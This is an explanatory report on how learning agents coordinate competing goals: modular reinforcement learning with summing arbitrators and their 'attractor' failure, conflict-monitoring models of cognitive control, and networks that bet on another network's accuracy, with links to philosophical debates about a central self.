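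The group's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports simulations in a wider range of environments. Modular agents again explored without prompting. They also coped better with environments that changed over time and still performed well as the number of needs grew, both of which the paper attributes to the built-in exploration and more efficient representation. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, describes the design as a set of independent sub-agents that compete only when the agent selects an action.

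Splitting the problem might help as goals multiply, because the number of situations a single learner may have to tell apart grows exponentially with the number of things that vary. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* raises the same difficulty for models of how people act. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple maze game with 76 positions, 75 possible fruit locations and two roaming ghosts, which together give about 10²⁸ possible states. A component responsible for one fruit needs to know only where the player is and whether that fruit is still there, so it has just 152 states to distinguish. In the 2022 grid experiment, though, every component received all the inputs, so any saving had to come from what each network learned to ignore.

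These results are good evidence that an agent can coordinate several competing needs without modelling its own components. They leave open whether such a model would help, because the experiments compared several learners with one, not a summing arbitrator with a better-informed one. Dulberg and colleagues left that comparison to future work and suggested that the better-informed arbitrator could be another learner that adjusts the weight of each drive as circumstances change.

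### Three goals and an agent that never moves

Addition can fail badly in a problem much simpler than the grid. An agent stands at a junction. Three parcels lie one step away, one each to the north, east and west. Each parcel is worth 1 and has its own component. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent may move one step or stay where it is.

Each component learns by *Q-learning*, the method Dulberg and colleagues used. Q-learning calculates the value of an action as if the learner will take its own best action at every later step. This is right for a learner that controls a body alone. A component in a modular agent shares the body with others, so calculating value this way amounts to assuming that this component alone will choose all later actions.

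The northern component values a move to the northern parcel at 1. After that move, each of the other two components would need to go back to the junction and then on to its own parcel, so each values the move at 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 1 + 2(0.81) = 2.62. If the agent stays put, each component calculates that it will collect its parcel on the next step, which is worth 0.9, and the total is 3(0.9) = 2.70. Staying has the higher total, so the agent stays. The same totals apply on every later step, so it never leaves the junction and earns 0. A tour of all three parcels would have earned 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴, or about 2.47.

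Each component's estimate of its own prospects is correct. If the northern component controlled the next step, it would get its parcel, and the same is true of the others. But only one of them can control that step, and the total includes all three estimates. In general, the components' best individual futures add up to at least as much value as the best future they can share, and to more wherever no single next step is best for all of them.

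With n parcels in n different directions, moving to one is worth 1 + (n − 1)γ² in total and staying is worth nγ. The agent stays when

nγ > 1 + (n − 1)γ².

Moving everything to one side and factorising gives

(1 − γ)[(n − 1)γ − 1] > 0.

Since γ is less than 1, the first factor is positive, and the condition reduces to γ > 1/(n − 1). With two parcels the threshold is 1, which no discount factor exceeds, so the agent always collects both. With three parcels the threshold is 0.5, with five it is 0.25, and with eleven it is 0.1. At γ = 0.9, an agent with two parcels earns 1.81, but if a third is added, it does not move and earns nothing unless one of the three is removed.

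Laroche and colleagues analyse this problem and call a state an *attractor* if the agent would rather stay there than make progress. They derive the same threshold of 0.5 for a player in a maze who is surrounded by three fruits and can stand still by walking into a wall. More generally, they prove that if the agent can undo every move, outcomes are certain and no reward is negative, then no state is an attractor as long as γ is at most 1/(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of available actions. With four directions of movement, this bound is one third, which is conservative because the three-fruit case is safe up to 0.5.

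Two goals can be enough to cause the trouble if reaching one rules out the other. Suppose one goal is worth 3 and the other 1, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either. Going for the larger goal has a total of 3, but at γ = 0.9 waiting has a total of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the agent waits. Laroche and colleagues compare this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it is equally hungry and thirsty, but they point out that the donkey, unlike the agent, faces a tie. Random tie-breaking would therefore not help the agent, which ranks waiting strictly above both goals even though one is worth three times the other.

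Laroche and colleagues show that a task cannot have an attractor if no action is ever worse for a component than a lost turn. Their example is scheduling, where an hour of machine time spent on one job delays the others but does not undo work on them. Movement through space does not meet this condition, because a step towards one goal is often a step away from another.

Another way to avoid this fault is to use a low discount factor, as Dulberg and colleagues did. They chose 0.5 because the single learner did best with it, but summing is also much less prone to the fault at that setting. We can't use the theorem to predict whether attractors would have appeared in their grid at 0.9, because their agents receive negative rewards whenever a level falls further from its set point. But a low discount factor makes an agent short-sighted. At 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth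 of its value.

### Why the faulty sum can still win

Summing agents have done surprisingly well given this fault. Laroche and colleagues partly explain why, using an experiment with five fruits on a five-by-five grid. They calculated the correct values under several definitions of success, including the ordinary discounted reward, which requires finding the best of the 120 orders in which to visit the fruits, and the sum of the components' separate values, which requires only the distance to each fruit.

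An agent that followed the exact values did much better with the ordinary definition than with the sum. But when neural networks had to estimate the values from only 1,000 examples, the sum did better because its values were easier to learn. Networks that learned each component's value separately improved faster still. The sum's advantage collapsed as the discount factor approached 1, where attractors dominate. So a learner with limited experience can gain more from a simple target that is slightly wrong than from a correct one that it can't learn in time. This may also partly explain the results in the homeostatic grid, where both agents had to learn everything in one life.

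### Valuing what the whole agent will do

The remedy is to change what each component assumes about the future. Russell and Zimdars found that when the components learn by a method called Sarsa, the arbitrator's totals lead to the best policy for the agent as a whole, whereas Q-learning leads to a worse one. After each step, both methods move the old estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the value of a next action. Q-learning uses the component's own best next action, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, whichever component favoured it.

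This removes the illusion at the junction. While the agent stands still, each component's value for staying falls towards 0, because staying leads only to more staying. Moving to a parcel is worth at least 1, so the agent moves. Once it has learned to tour the parcels in a fixed order, the components' values for the first move are 1, 0.81 and 0.66. These add up to 2.47, which is what the tour actually earns. Waiting one step before setting off is worth 0.9 times that, or 2.22.

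Laroche and colleagues treat this remedy as one of three assumptions a component can make about how later actions will be chosen. *Egocentric* planning, which Q-learning uses, assumes that the component will choose them all. *Agnostic* planning assumes that they will be random. *Empathic* planning assumes that the arbitrator will choose them, as it actually will. Laroche and colleagues compared the three in the maze game, where the player earns 1 point for a fruit and loses 10 for touching a ghost.

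| Planning | Discount factor | Result in the maze game |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 0.9 | The player goes to the centre and stays until a ghost comes near |
| Egocentric | 0.4 | Near-optimal, and slightly the fastest to train |
| Agnostic | 0.9 | Fairly good, but the player rarely eats all the fruit |
| Empathic | 0.9 | Near-optimal, though the player struggles with the last fruits |

The agnostic player does poorly near ghosts because its components plan as if it will move at random. A random walk near a ghost often ends in a collision, so the components undervalue every fruit in the area. An agent that planned this way would also refuse to cross a bridge if a random step could make it fall off.

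The comparison comes close to an ablation. The three rows with a discount factor of 0.9 differ in how the components model the rest of the agent. The player freezes when they have no model and manages fairly well when they treat the rest as a random agent. When they model the real arbitrator, it does nearly as well as possible. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 can match that result without such a model. But when Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the short-sighted components could no longer detect distant fruit, and the empathic player did better than they did even when its noise had 100 times the variance.

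Empathic planning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if every component observes the full state of the world, because the arbitrator's next choice depends on all the goals at once. That loses the reduction from 10²⁸ states to 152. A component that observes only its own fruit has to estimate what the arbitrator will do, and Laroche and colleagues can't prove that learning converges in that case, though they never saw it fail to. Sarsa may also benefit less from the exploration that happens while other components steer. A Q-learning component can learn its own best route during that time because it evaluates a policy different from the one the agent is following, but this also makes its values too optimistic.

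### Whether this is a model of the other components

A component trained with Sarsa does acquire information about the others, and a change in them can make that information wrong. In the tour, the third component's value is 0.66 instead of 1 because the agent will spend four steps on other parcels first. If those parcels disappeared, the correct value would be 1, but the component would still have a value of 0.66 until it relearned.

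That is still not a model of the other components. A locked door that delayed the agent by four steps would have produced the same 0.66, and the component cannot distinguish the two causes. It also could not use the number to predict what the other components would do at a different junction. The number represents how soon a reward will come. The other components are among the reasons for the delay, but the number does not record this, just as the robot's map might list a corridor as slow without recording that a porter blocks it every morning.

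The estimate that a component needs when it sees only part of the world is a better candidate. In Laroche and colleagues' equations, it is a function that takes the component's view of the situation and returns the action that the arbitrator will choose. If an engineer stores this function separately, it meets the definition of a model. It predicts how the whole agent will behave, it can be wrong, and retraining another component could make it wrong even if the maze stayed the same. It also counts as metarepresentation in the broad sense, because the agent it predicts pursues goals. But it is a thin kind, since it predicts that the player will turn left without representing which fruit the player is after. If the component instead only learns from whatever action comes next, the same information stays mixed into its values and there is no separate model.

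### Whether coordination needs a centre

The 2023 paper suggests that its results may explain why people have so long described themselves as made up of several selves. This relates to an older philosophical dispute about whether anything in a person coordinates the rest. *Saving the Baby* (Ismael 2006) describes Daniel Dennett's view that nothing does. In Dennett's account, many subsystems in the brain produce behaviour together without supervision, and the "I" that seems to direct them is a useful fiction, a story that the brain composes for other people and then believes. His favourite comparison is a termite colony, which builds mounds and organises foraging trips although each termite only responds to what is around it. He and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey wrote in 1998 that most systems on Earth that appear to have central controllers do not have them.

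Ismael accepts much of this, including the absence of any inner observer to whom the brain presents its results. She disagrees about whether the running self-description helps control behaviour. She imagines a ship that steers by a map. Crew members take readings and pass them on without needing to know where the ship is. The readings fix the ship's position on the map, a comparison with the destination yields a course, and the crew set the rudder to follow it. The ship moves, new readings come in, and the cycle repeats. Nobody on board has to be in charge. The map is the centre, because all the information meets there and the orders come from it. On Dennett's picture, as Ismael describes it, the brain also keeps such a map and even deliberates over it, but the result affects only what the person says, while other subsystems control behaviour. She thinks it unlikely that evolution would produce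 such resource-intensive equipment and then leave it idle.

In *Self-Organization and Self-Governance* (2010), Ismael calls ships of this kind self-governing and contrasts them with self-organizing systems such as slime moulds. When food is short, the separate cells of a slime mould release a chemical, which causes their neighbours to release more. Each cell moves towards the highest concentration, so the cells gather in one place and form a stalk and a cap. The concentration carries information about the whole group and controls each member, but no part of the mould contains a plan.

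A summing agent partly resembles the ship and partly the slime mould. As on the ship, all control passes through a single point, the arbitrator, but nothing there represents where the agent is or where it is going. The totals are more like the slime mould's chemical. The components jointly produce them, and the totals then determine what every component experiences next. With Sarsa, the agent's behaviour also shapes the values that guide it. These agents therefore support one part of Dennett's case, that well-coordinated behaviour is no proof of a central model, but they can't support his claim about people, who may have such a model and use it.

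Ismael argues that the map lets a system change its responses when its situation changes, even if what it senses at that moment does not. If hospital staff tell the robot that the charging dock is closed, a robot that plans on a map can mark the closure and change its route immediately. A summing robot's battery manager keeps assigning a high value to the dock until the robot has gone there and failed to charge. The Princeton agents did adapt to change without a map, but they kept learning throughout, and their inputs included the level that the experimenters fixed at 20. The dock closure is a harder test because the robot has to adjust before it experiences the consequences.

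Even if Ismael is right about the map, it falls well short of a model of components. The ship's map shows the ship and the coast but not the navigator's habit of misreading the compass. In this report's terms, the map is a self-model. It becomes metarepresentation only if the agent also keeps track of its own thoughts and records them as thoughts, as Ismael says people do.

In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea asks when an AI system counts as an agent. In a summary from April 2026, he observes that many accounts consider only how well a system represents goals and works out how to reach them. A system could excel at both and still defeat itself by advancing one goal at another's expense, then doing the reverse a moment later. His example is a guest at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of friends, and who must weigh the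 two in a fairly stable way to get much of either. Shea therefore treats mechanisms for coherence as a dimension of agency in their own right. He adds that systems need these mechanisms more as their machinery for pursuing goals becomes more complex, and that engineers can supply them through a system's architecture or training.

Addition with fixed weights is an architectural coherence mechanism that needs no metarepresentation. It also shows that a stable way of weighing goals isn't sufficient. The agent at the junction weighs its three parcels identically at every step and never reverses itself, yet it gets nothing. Shea's looser formula, that an agent should not act in a self-undermining way, does apply here, because each wait is worthwhile only for the sake of a move that the next wait prevents. The threshold of 1/(n − 1) is also a simple, exact example of his point about complexity,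 since a rule that coordinates two goals perfectly can fail when a third is added.

Adding the components' values also hides disagreement between them. An action that two components each value at 5 has the same total as an action that one values at 10 and the other at 0. This matters because egocentric values add up to too much when components disagree about the next step. Comparing the components' preferred actions before adding their values would warn an arbitrator where its totals were least reliable.

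## Regulating competing tasks with a conflict signal

An arbitrator that only adds up its components' values does not record whether the components agreed. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) proposed that the human brain does track disagreement, by measuring how strongly incompatible responses are active at the same time. They wanted to explain how people come to concentrate harder when a task requires it. Earlier theories mostly described what this control does and not what triggers it, so it seemed like a little person in the head who knows when to step in. Botvinick and colleagues suggested conflict as the trigger, because conflict tends to be high when control is too weak for the task.

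### The Stroop task and its network

In the Stroop task, people see a colour word and name the colour of the ink. They are slower when the word and the ink differ (an *incongruent* trial, such as RED in green ink) than when they match (a *congruent* trial). Reading is so practised that the word activates its own response even though the task is to ignore it.

Botvinick and colleagues used an existing neural network that performs this task. Some of its units stand for ink colours and others for words, and both kinds excite two output units, one for saying "red" and one for saying "green". The connections from the word units are stronger, so a separate unit that stands for the task of naming colours boosts the colour pathway. The output units inhibit each other, so one eventually wins. When RED appears in green ink, both output units become active for a while, and the weaker the boost from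 the task unit, the more they compete.

To this network Botvinick and colleagues added one unit that measures the *energy* of the output units:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two output units, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them, and the sum counts each pair once. The weight is negative because the units inhibit each other, so E is positive whenever both are active.

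With two units and a weight of −1, E is the product of the activations. Activations of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, although the total activation is the same. Two units at 0.1 give 0.01, because two weak tendencies hardly compete. If one unit is fully active and the other is inactive, E is zero. Three units at 0.5 give 0.75, because there are three pairs.

Energy also rises around errors. In the flanker task, people identify the middle letter of a row such as SSHSS. When a network performing this task responds too early and gets it wrong, it keeps processing the letters, so the correct response becomes active while the wrong one is still fading. The resulting conflict can signal an error even if nothing in the network compares the response with the right answer.

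### From conflict to control

The conflict on one trial sets the level of control, C, for the next:

C(t + 1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)(αE(t) + β)

The constants α and β convert energy into units of control, and λ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how slowly control changes. Suppose λ = 0.5, α = 2, β = 0 and control is at 0.3. A trial with a conflict of 0.25 raises control to 0.4, and a trial with a conflict of 0.09 lowers it to 0.24. In the Stroop network, control, C, is the input to the colour-naming unit. An incongruent trial therefore strengthens the colour pathway on the next trial, and a run of easy trials lets it weaken.

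Networks with this loop reproduced three patterns in human behaviour. In the flanker task, people who have just seen a row with mismatched letters are faster if the next row is also mismatched but slower if it is matched. In the Stroop task, the word interferes less when 37.5 per cent of trials are incongruent than when 12.5 per cent are. After an error in a simple choice task, people become slower and more accurate for several trials. With the same settings, the network for the third pattern also reproduced a tendency for neighbouring correct trials to have similar reaction times, which adjusting only after errors would not explain.

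Botvinick and colleagues chose the constants separately for each task, so these fits show that the loop could produce the behaviour, not that people use it. Some of the patterns also have rival explanations. For example, if a task has only a few stimuli, some trials repeat the previous one exactly, and people may be faster on those because of the repetition.

### What the number leaves out

Suppose the hospital robot's planner and battery manager push equally hard for different turns at a corridor junction. The energy used as the conflict signal is the same whether the conflict is over a slightly longer route or a trip that would leave the robot with a flat battery. It doesn't show which goals conflict, why they conflict, or whether resolving the conflict is worth the effort.

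The simulations worked with so little information because Botvinick and colleagues had fixed in advance what control would change, and conflict only adjusted its strength. In the Stroop network, high conflict strengthens attention to colour. In the choice task, it weakens a signal that prepares both responses, so each needs more evidence before it is selected. Botvinick and colleagues point out that a set of units, each sensitive to conflict between particular representations, could also indicate what kind of control is needed.

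A low value can also be misleading, because there is no conflict when the wrong response wins outright and the correct one never becomes active. Botvinick and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to wait two seconds before responding. The participants' errors did not produce the electrical brain signal that normally accompanies errors, perhaps because the competition between responses was already over.

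### Whether more control is worth it

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, treat conflict as one of several inputs to a decision about effort, alongside errors, delays, pain and the prospect of reward. A control signal in their theory has an identity, such as "name the colour", and an intensity. Its expected value is

EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal).

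The sum covers the possible outcomes, such as a correct response or an error. The value of an outcome includes its immediate reward and the discounted value of the best control signal available afterwards. The cost rises with the intensity of the control signal. Shenhav and colleagues include this cost because people avoid tasks that demand control, and will sometimes accept a delay or a smaller reward to avoid them.

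The figures below are invented. An error is worth nothing, and the calculation ignores later trials.

| Level of control | Chance of a correct response | Cost | EVC if correct is worth 10 | EVC if correct is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Low | 0.80 | 1 | 7 | 23 |
| Medium | 0.90 | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| High | 0.95 | 6 | 3.5 | 22.5 |

At the smaller reward, low control is best, because moving from low to medium adds one point of expected reward but brings a two-point penalty. Tripling the reward makes medium control best. High control gives the most correct responses but is not the best choice at either reward.

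The two theories differ most when a task is nearly impossible. If the ink is so faint that each level of control adds only 0.02 to the chance of a correct response, the best choice at a reward of 10 is to exert no control. But faint ink can keep both responses active, and a simple conflict loop would then increase control.

To use the formula, the agent must estimate how each level of control would change its performance. Shenhav and colleagues' equation specifies what the brain should maximise, but not how the brain learns the probabilities needed for this estimate.

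### What the brain signal measures

Botvinick and colleagues attributed conflict monitoring to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Brain scans show more activity there on incongruent trials, especially when the previous trial was congruent and control has relaxed. We would expect this pattern if the region detects conflict, whereas a region that exerts control should be less active when control has relaxed.

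But incongruent trials also take longer, and the blood-flow signal that scanners measure grows with the duration of neural activity. Any region that stays active until the person responds could therefore appear to detect conflict. Jack Grinband and colleagues tested this in 2011 by selecting trials by reaction time. The difference in the cingulate disappeared when the two kinds of trial took equally long, and reversed when the congruent trials took longer, as Beldzik and Ullsperger recount in *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects* (2024).

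Yeung, Cohen and Botvinick (2011) replied in *Errors of interpretation and modeling* that Grinband's group had misread the theory by assuming that incongruent trials always involve more conflict. A lapse of attention can produce strong competition on a congruent trial too. They added that "time on task" describes a correlation between brain activity and reaction time without identifying a psychological process that connects them. Because competing responses slow each other down, matching trials by reaction time may remove part of the conflict it is meant to isolate.

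This defence works less well for tasks with only one possible response. Weissman and Carp (2013), in *The Congruency Effect in the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex*, scanned 24 adults during such a task and during one with interfering responses, and concluded that time on task explained activity in this region better than response conflict did. *Reclaiming the Stroop Effect Back From Control to Input-Driven Attention and Perception* argues that defining conflict broadly enough to include even single-response tasks makes the concept practically useless.

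Some rival theories explain the region's activity in terms of prediction. Yeung and Nieuwenhuis's *Dissociating response conflict and error likelihood in anterior cingulate cortex* describes one in which the region learns how likely errors are. In another, the region predicts the outcomes of actions and responds to prediction errors, which are differences between the predicted and actual outcomes. This second theory fits a result that Botvinick and colleagues found awkward. Telling people that they have just made a mistake can produce much the same brain signal as the mistake itself, although it is not obvious which responses are then in conflict. Botvinick and colleagues concluded that the region probably monitors several signs of trouble, including conflict.

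More direct evidence comes from patients who were about to have part of the cingulate destroyed in an operation called a cingulotomy. Sameer Sheth and colleagues reported in 2012 that single neurons there responded to conflict, and that after the operation the patients no longer adjusted to conflict on the previous trial. The operation is close to an ablation, so the result suggests that the region contributes to the adjustment. But the operation removes all of the tissue's functions, so it can't establish that the adjustment depended on a measure of conflict. The neurons also fired more on incongruent trials that followed other incongruent trials, the reverse of the pattern in the scans. Shenhav and colleagues attribute the scan results to monitoring and the neural recordings to the choice of a control level. Their theory allows both, but doesn't explain why each method detects a different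 one.

Beldzik and Ullsperger's experiment suggests that part of the dispute may be about where the conflict signal is. They recorded brain activity from 35 people during the Stroop task and a similar task, and statistically controlled for reaction time. The pre-supplementary motor area, which lies near the cingulate, still responded more strongly on incongruent trials, and its activity also reflected adjustments after conflict. Activity in the cingulate seemed to reflect preparation based on how often conflict occurred, possibly through learned associations. A brain rhythm measured at the scalp, another supposed marker of conflict, gave partly null results. These findings support a conflict signal that doesn't just reflect reaction time, but not the original claim that it comes from the cingulate.

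### Whether a conflict signal is a metarepresentation

In the simulations, the energy value stands for competition between two representations of possible responses, and it guides behaviour. It could be wrong, for example if a faulty connection hid one of the output units from the monitor. These features make it a metarepresentation in the broad sense, though it is a single reading and not a model. It is not a metarepresentation in the strict sense, because nothing in it represents that the output units stand for anything. The value 0.25 would be the same if they stood for letters or directions of travel.

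The dispute about the brain matters here too, because if the brain uses its signal only to measure elapsed time, the signal is about how long processing has lasted, not about a disagreement between representations. If an agent stores the estimates needed to calculate the expected value of control, those estimates do form a model. They predict how the agent's own processing would respond to each level of control, and they can be wrong, as when someone underestimates how much concentrating would help. This is metarepresentation in the broad sense, but the agent doesn't need to represent its responses as representations.

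### Conflict signals in machines

Engineers were using related signals before 2001. Botvinick and colleagues describe a self-steering vehicle that Dean Pomerleau built with a neural network and a video camera. On an ordinary road, activity across the network's output units formed a single bell-shaped bump centred on the chosen direction. At a fork, each road activated its own steering response and the pattern lost that shape. Pomerleau measured the difference between the actual pattern and the nearest single bump, and the vehicle used a large difference as a signal that it needed outside guidance. Like energy, this measure did not identify which road to take.

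When Soar, a problem-solving architecture from the 1980s, selects incompatible rules at the same time, it reaches an impasse, and this conflict starts a further round of problem-solving. By contrast, conflict in the Stroop network only changes the strength of a response that the designers had already chosen.

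## Networks that learn to judge another network's output

A conflict signal does not reveal an error when the wrong response wins without competition. A system that had learned to recognize its own mistakes might still detect the error. In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) trained pairs of neural networks to do this. One network performs a task, and the other bets high or low on whether the first network's answer is right.

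The bets come from experiments by Persaud and colleagues, who used gambling to test awareness. People who are aware of what they know should bet high when they are right and low when they are wrong. If they answer better than chance but bet no better than chance, they seem to be using knowledge they are not aware of having.

### How the betting network works

In two of the three simulations, the task network is an *autoassociator*, which learns to reproduce its input as its output. For each pair of input and output units, a *comparator* unit subtracts the output from the input. If three inputs are 1, 0 and 0 and the outputs are 0.7, 0.2 and 0, the differences are 0.3, −0.2 and 0. Two betting units, one for high bets and one for low bets, each take a weighted sum of the differences, and the more active unit determines the bet.

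The comparator needs no training, but the betting units learn their weights from feedback. Their target is a high bet when the task network is right and a low bet when it is wrong. Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues (2012), in *Higher order thoughts in action*, explain why the betting network might detect information that the task network can't use. The task network learns only from the sum of its squared errors, which is 0.09 for differences of both (0.3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −0.3). The betting network receives the whole pattern of differences, so it can learn that one of these patterns usually accompanies a mistake and the other doesn't.

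This design relies on having the correct answer available immediately, which is unusual. An autoassociator's output can be compared with its input because the two should match. The hospital robot's planner can't check its estimate until the robot arrives. *Engineering Sentience* (2025) proposes other training signals for such cases, including occasional feedback on whether an answer was right and an average of many noisy readings in place of the true value.

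An output labelled "confidence" may not measure confidence if it lacks a suitable training signal. An agent in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (2026) has an output with that label, but the extra training signal for its metacognition module penalises only errors in predicting the agent's next internal states. That signal does not tie the output to the agent's chance of being right.

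### Three betting tasks

Persaud's group tested GY, a patient with blindsight who can often locate stimuli he says he doesn't see. To simulate this, Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 pairs of networks to detect stimuli and bet at the same time. They tested the networks on the same patterns, with added noise to represent faint stimuli in GY's blind field.

In the second task, people memorise letter strings such as TSXVPP without knowing that the strings follow a grammar. They can then sort new strings by whether they are grammatical better than chance, but they bet poorly until somebody explains the rules. The simulation represented these two conditions by short and long training of the task network.

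The grammar simulation also tested whether a betting network can judge answers about unfamiliar material. Pasquali and colleagues first trained each pair of networks on random patterns, letting the task network learn only half of them. They then reset the task network, froze the betting network, and began the grammar training.

In the table, a good bet is a high bet on a right answer or a low bet on a wrong one. The last two columns follow from the published proportions.

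| Who is betting | Right answers (%) | Good bets (%) | Right after a high bet (%) | Right after a low bet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GY, faint stimuli | 74 | 32 | 67 | 76 |
| Networks, noisy stimuli | 78.5 | 48.5 | 94 | 72 |
| GY, clear stimuli | 90 | 80 | 97 | 69 |
| Networks, clear stimuli | 80 | 66 | 92 | 66 |
| People, before learning the rules | 80.5 | 49 | 85 | 77 |
| Networks, short training | 72 | 56 | 81 | 65 |
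| People, after learning the rules | 73 | 73 | 88 | 51 |
| Networks, long training | 98 | 65 | 99 | 96 |

The networks reproduce the main pattern, in which good bets are rarer in the conditions that represent low awareness. But the share of good bets also depends on how willing the bettor is to bet high. With noisy stimuli, the networks bet high on only 31 per cent of trials, but they still did so when their answers were most likely to be right, which GY did not. Timmermans and colleagues reanalysed the networks and also found that noise had made the bets cautious without destroying the information in them. They cite later work by Overgaard and colleagues suggesting that the same is true of blindsight, and that offering only two bets hides it.

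The simulation matches the human experiment less closely on the grammar task. Persaud's group shortened the time people had to view each string, so that learning the rules would improve their bets without raising their accuracy. The simulation omitted this step. After long training, the networks were right 98 per cent of the time but still bet low on 36 per cent of trials, so always betting high would have produced far more good bets. The more useful result comes from short training, where a frozen betting network could partly separate right answers from wrong ones on strings it had never encountered.

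The third task, the Iowa gambling task, has no correct answer to compare responses with. Participants choose a card from one of four decks and bet on whether it will win. They usually start choosing good decks well before they start betting well, but the gap narrows if experimenters question them about their strategy. In the simulation, the betting network reads the task network's *hidden units*, the layer between input and output, and learns to bet high when the card brings a reward. Pasquali and colleagues represented low and high awareness by giving the betting network a slow or fast learning rate. Bets lagged behind deck choices at the slow rate but kept up at the fast rate. This follows almost directly from the learning rates, so it is weak evidence about why people's bets lag. The betting network is also betting on a card, and Pasquali and colleagues accept that it doesn't represent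 the accuracy of the task network's knowledge.

### Whether the bets need a second level

*Signal detection theory*, a standard account of decisions under noise, can explain how an observer bets well using a single signal. Suppose that the signal averages +1 when a light flashes and −1 when it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two cases are equally common. An observer who reports a flash whenever the signal is above 0 is right 84 per cent of the time. To bet as well, she needs only two extra boundaries on the same signal. If she bets high whenever it is above +1 or below −1, her answers are right on 96 per cent of her high bets and 72 per cent of her low ones, close to the networks' 94 and 72 per cent with noisy stimuli.

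Pasquali and colleagues reply that their comparator networks bet on how well the output fits the input rather than on the strength of that signal, since a strong signal doesn't guarantee a good fit. Timmermans and colleagues add that signal detection theory describes the boundaries without explaining how a brain comes to have them, whereas the networks learn theirs. That makes the theory incomplete but not wrong, since an observer could also learn from feedback where to put her boundaries.

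A finding by Scott and colleagues is harder for the single-signal account to explain. In a grammar task, people whose answers were no better than chance could still tell, better than chance, which of their answers were right. If one signal determined both the answer and the bet, a signal useless for answering would be useless for betting too. The comparator design at least allows this result, because the pattern of errors may contain information that the answer doesn't use.

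The simulations only partly support this reply. Timmermans and colleagues tested the networks after every block of training. In the grammar task, the bets improved along with the answers, as one would expect from a simple hierarchy. But in the blindsight task, the bets were most sensitive when the networks were only beginning to detect the stimuli. Some versions of signal detection theory also include a second level of processing. Timmermans and colleagues report that in one comparison, these hierarchical models fitted better than models with a single stream or two separate channels. That result counts against the single-signal account, but also against their own preference for partly separate channels.

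### Redescription

Pasquali and colleagues base their design on *redescription*, an idea from the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith. A network trained on a grammar contains knowledge of it but can use that knowledge only to process strings. Redescription turns such knowledge into a form that the rest of the system can use. The comparator does this in a small way by turning the task network's errors into a pattern that another network can take as input.

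In *Learning to be conscious*, Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues expand this idea into a theory of consciousness called the *self-organizing metarepresentational account*. They assume that neural processing is unconscious in itself, that it builds up gradually as it passes through the brain, and that the brain never stops learning. On this view, the brain learns to be conscious by continually redescribing its own activity to itself. They add that a creature has experiences only if it has also learned to care about some of its states more than others.

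The account proposes which representations need control, grading them by strength, stability over time, and distinctness from their competitors. Weak representations barely affect behaviour, so controlling them would achieve little. Very strong ones, such as those behind a practised skill, can run without supervision as long as their effects remain useful. Those in between are strong enough to cause mistakes but not yet reliable, and Cleeremans and colleagues consider them the best candidates for redescription. A learner driver, for example, would need to monitor her gear changes more than an experienced driver would.

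The betting networks show that a simple form of redescription is possible, but they don't test whether redescription produces experience. Pasquali and colleagues state that none of their networks is conscious. The networks also can't show that redescription improves control, because the betting network in the 2010 design has no influence on the task network. Timmermans and colleagues call this a substantial limitation. A betting network that could act on the task network during processing might correct an answer before the task network produced it.

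### Betting networks in game-playing agents

*Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems* (Vargas Mazuera, 2025), a master's thesis from the Université de Montréal, describes a system called MAPS. It combines a betting network with a *cascade*, in which the task network's activity is meant to build up over 50 small steps. Training uses the errors in the bets to adjust the weights of both networks. But in the published equations the bets play no role in choosing an action, so low confidence never makes the agent reconsider a move.

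On the blindsight and grammar tasks, with 500 runs per version, the cascade accounted for most of the improvement. In the grammar task with short training, accuracy was 54 per cent with neither the betting network nor the cascade, 57 per cent with the betting network alone, 61 per cent with the cascade alone, and 62 per cent with both.

In games, no correct answer is available as a target for the bets, so MAPS uses a high bet as the target when the latest reward exceeds a moving average of recent rewards. "Confidence" here therefore means that rewards are improving. An agent that plays well and collects the same reward at every step would be trained to bet low.

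The thesis reports tests of MAPS on five simplified Atari games and shorter tests on four worlds from Melting Pot, a collection of environments with several agents. The table gives average rewards over three runs, measured during validation for the Atari games and during training for Melting Pot. The last column gives the results for an *actor-critic* agent, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how good they are.

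| Environment | Neither | Betting network only | Cascade only | Both (MAPS) | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Asterix | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Breakout | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| Space Invaders | 19.7 | 21.0 | 29.6 | 26.8 | 59.3 |
| Freeway | 29.0 | 25.0 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 0.2 |
| Harvest Partnership | 29.2 | 29.0 | 27.2 | 34.5 | 24.6 |
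| Harvest Closed | 19.5 | 19.2 | 26.1 | 25.2 | 39.4 |
| Chemistry | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.11 | 1.41 |
| Territory Inside Out | 57.9 | 54.0 | 42.0 | 48.5 | 102.0 |

The betting network alone made no reliable difference to reward. The thesis describes the network's gain in Asterix as significant, with a t-score of 2.22, but the threshold for comparing three runs with three is about 2.78 at the usual 5 per cent level.

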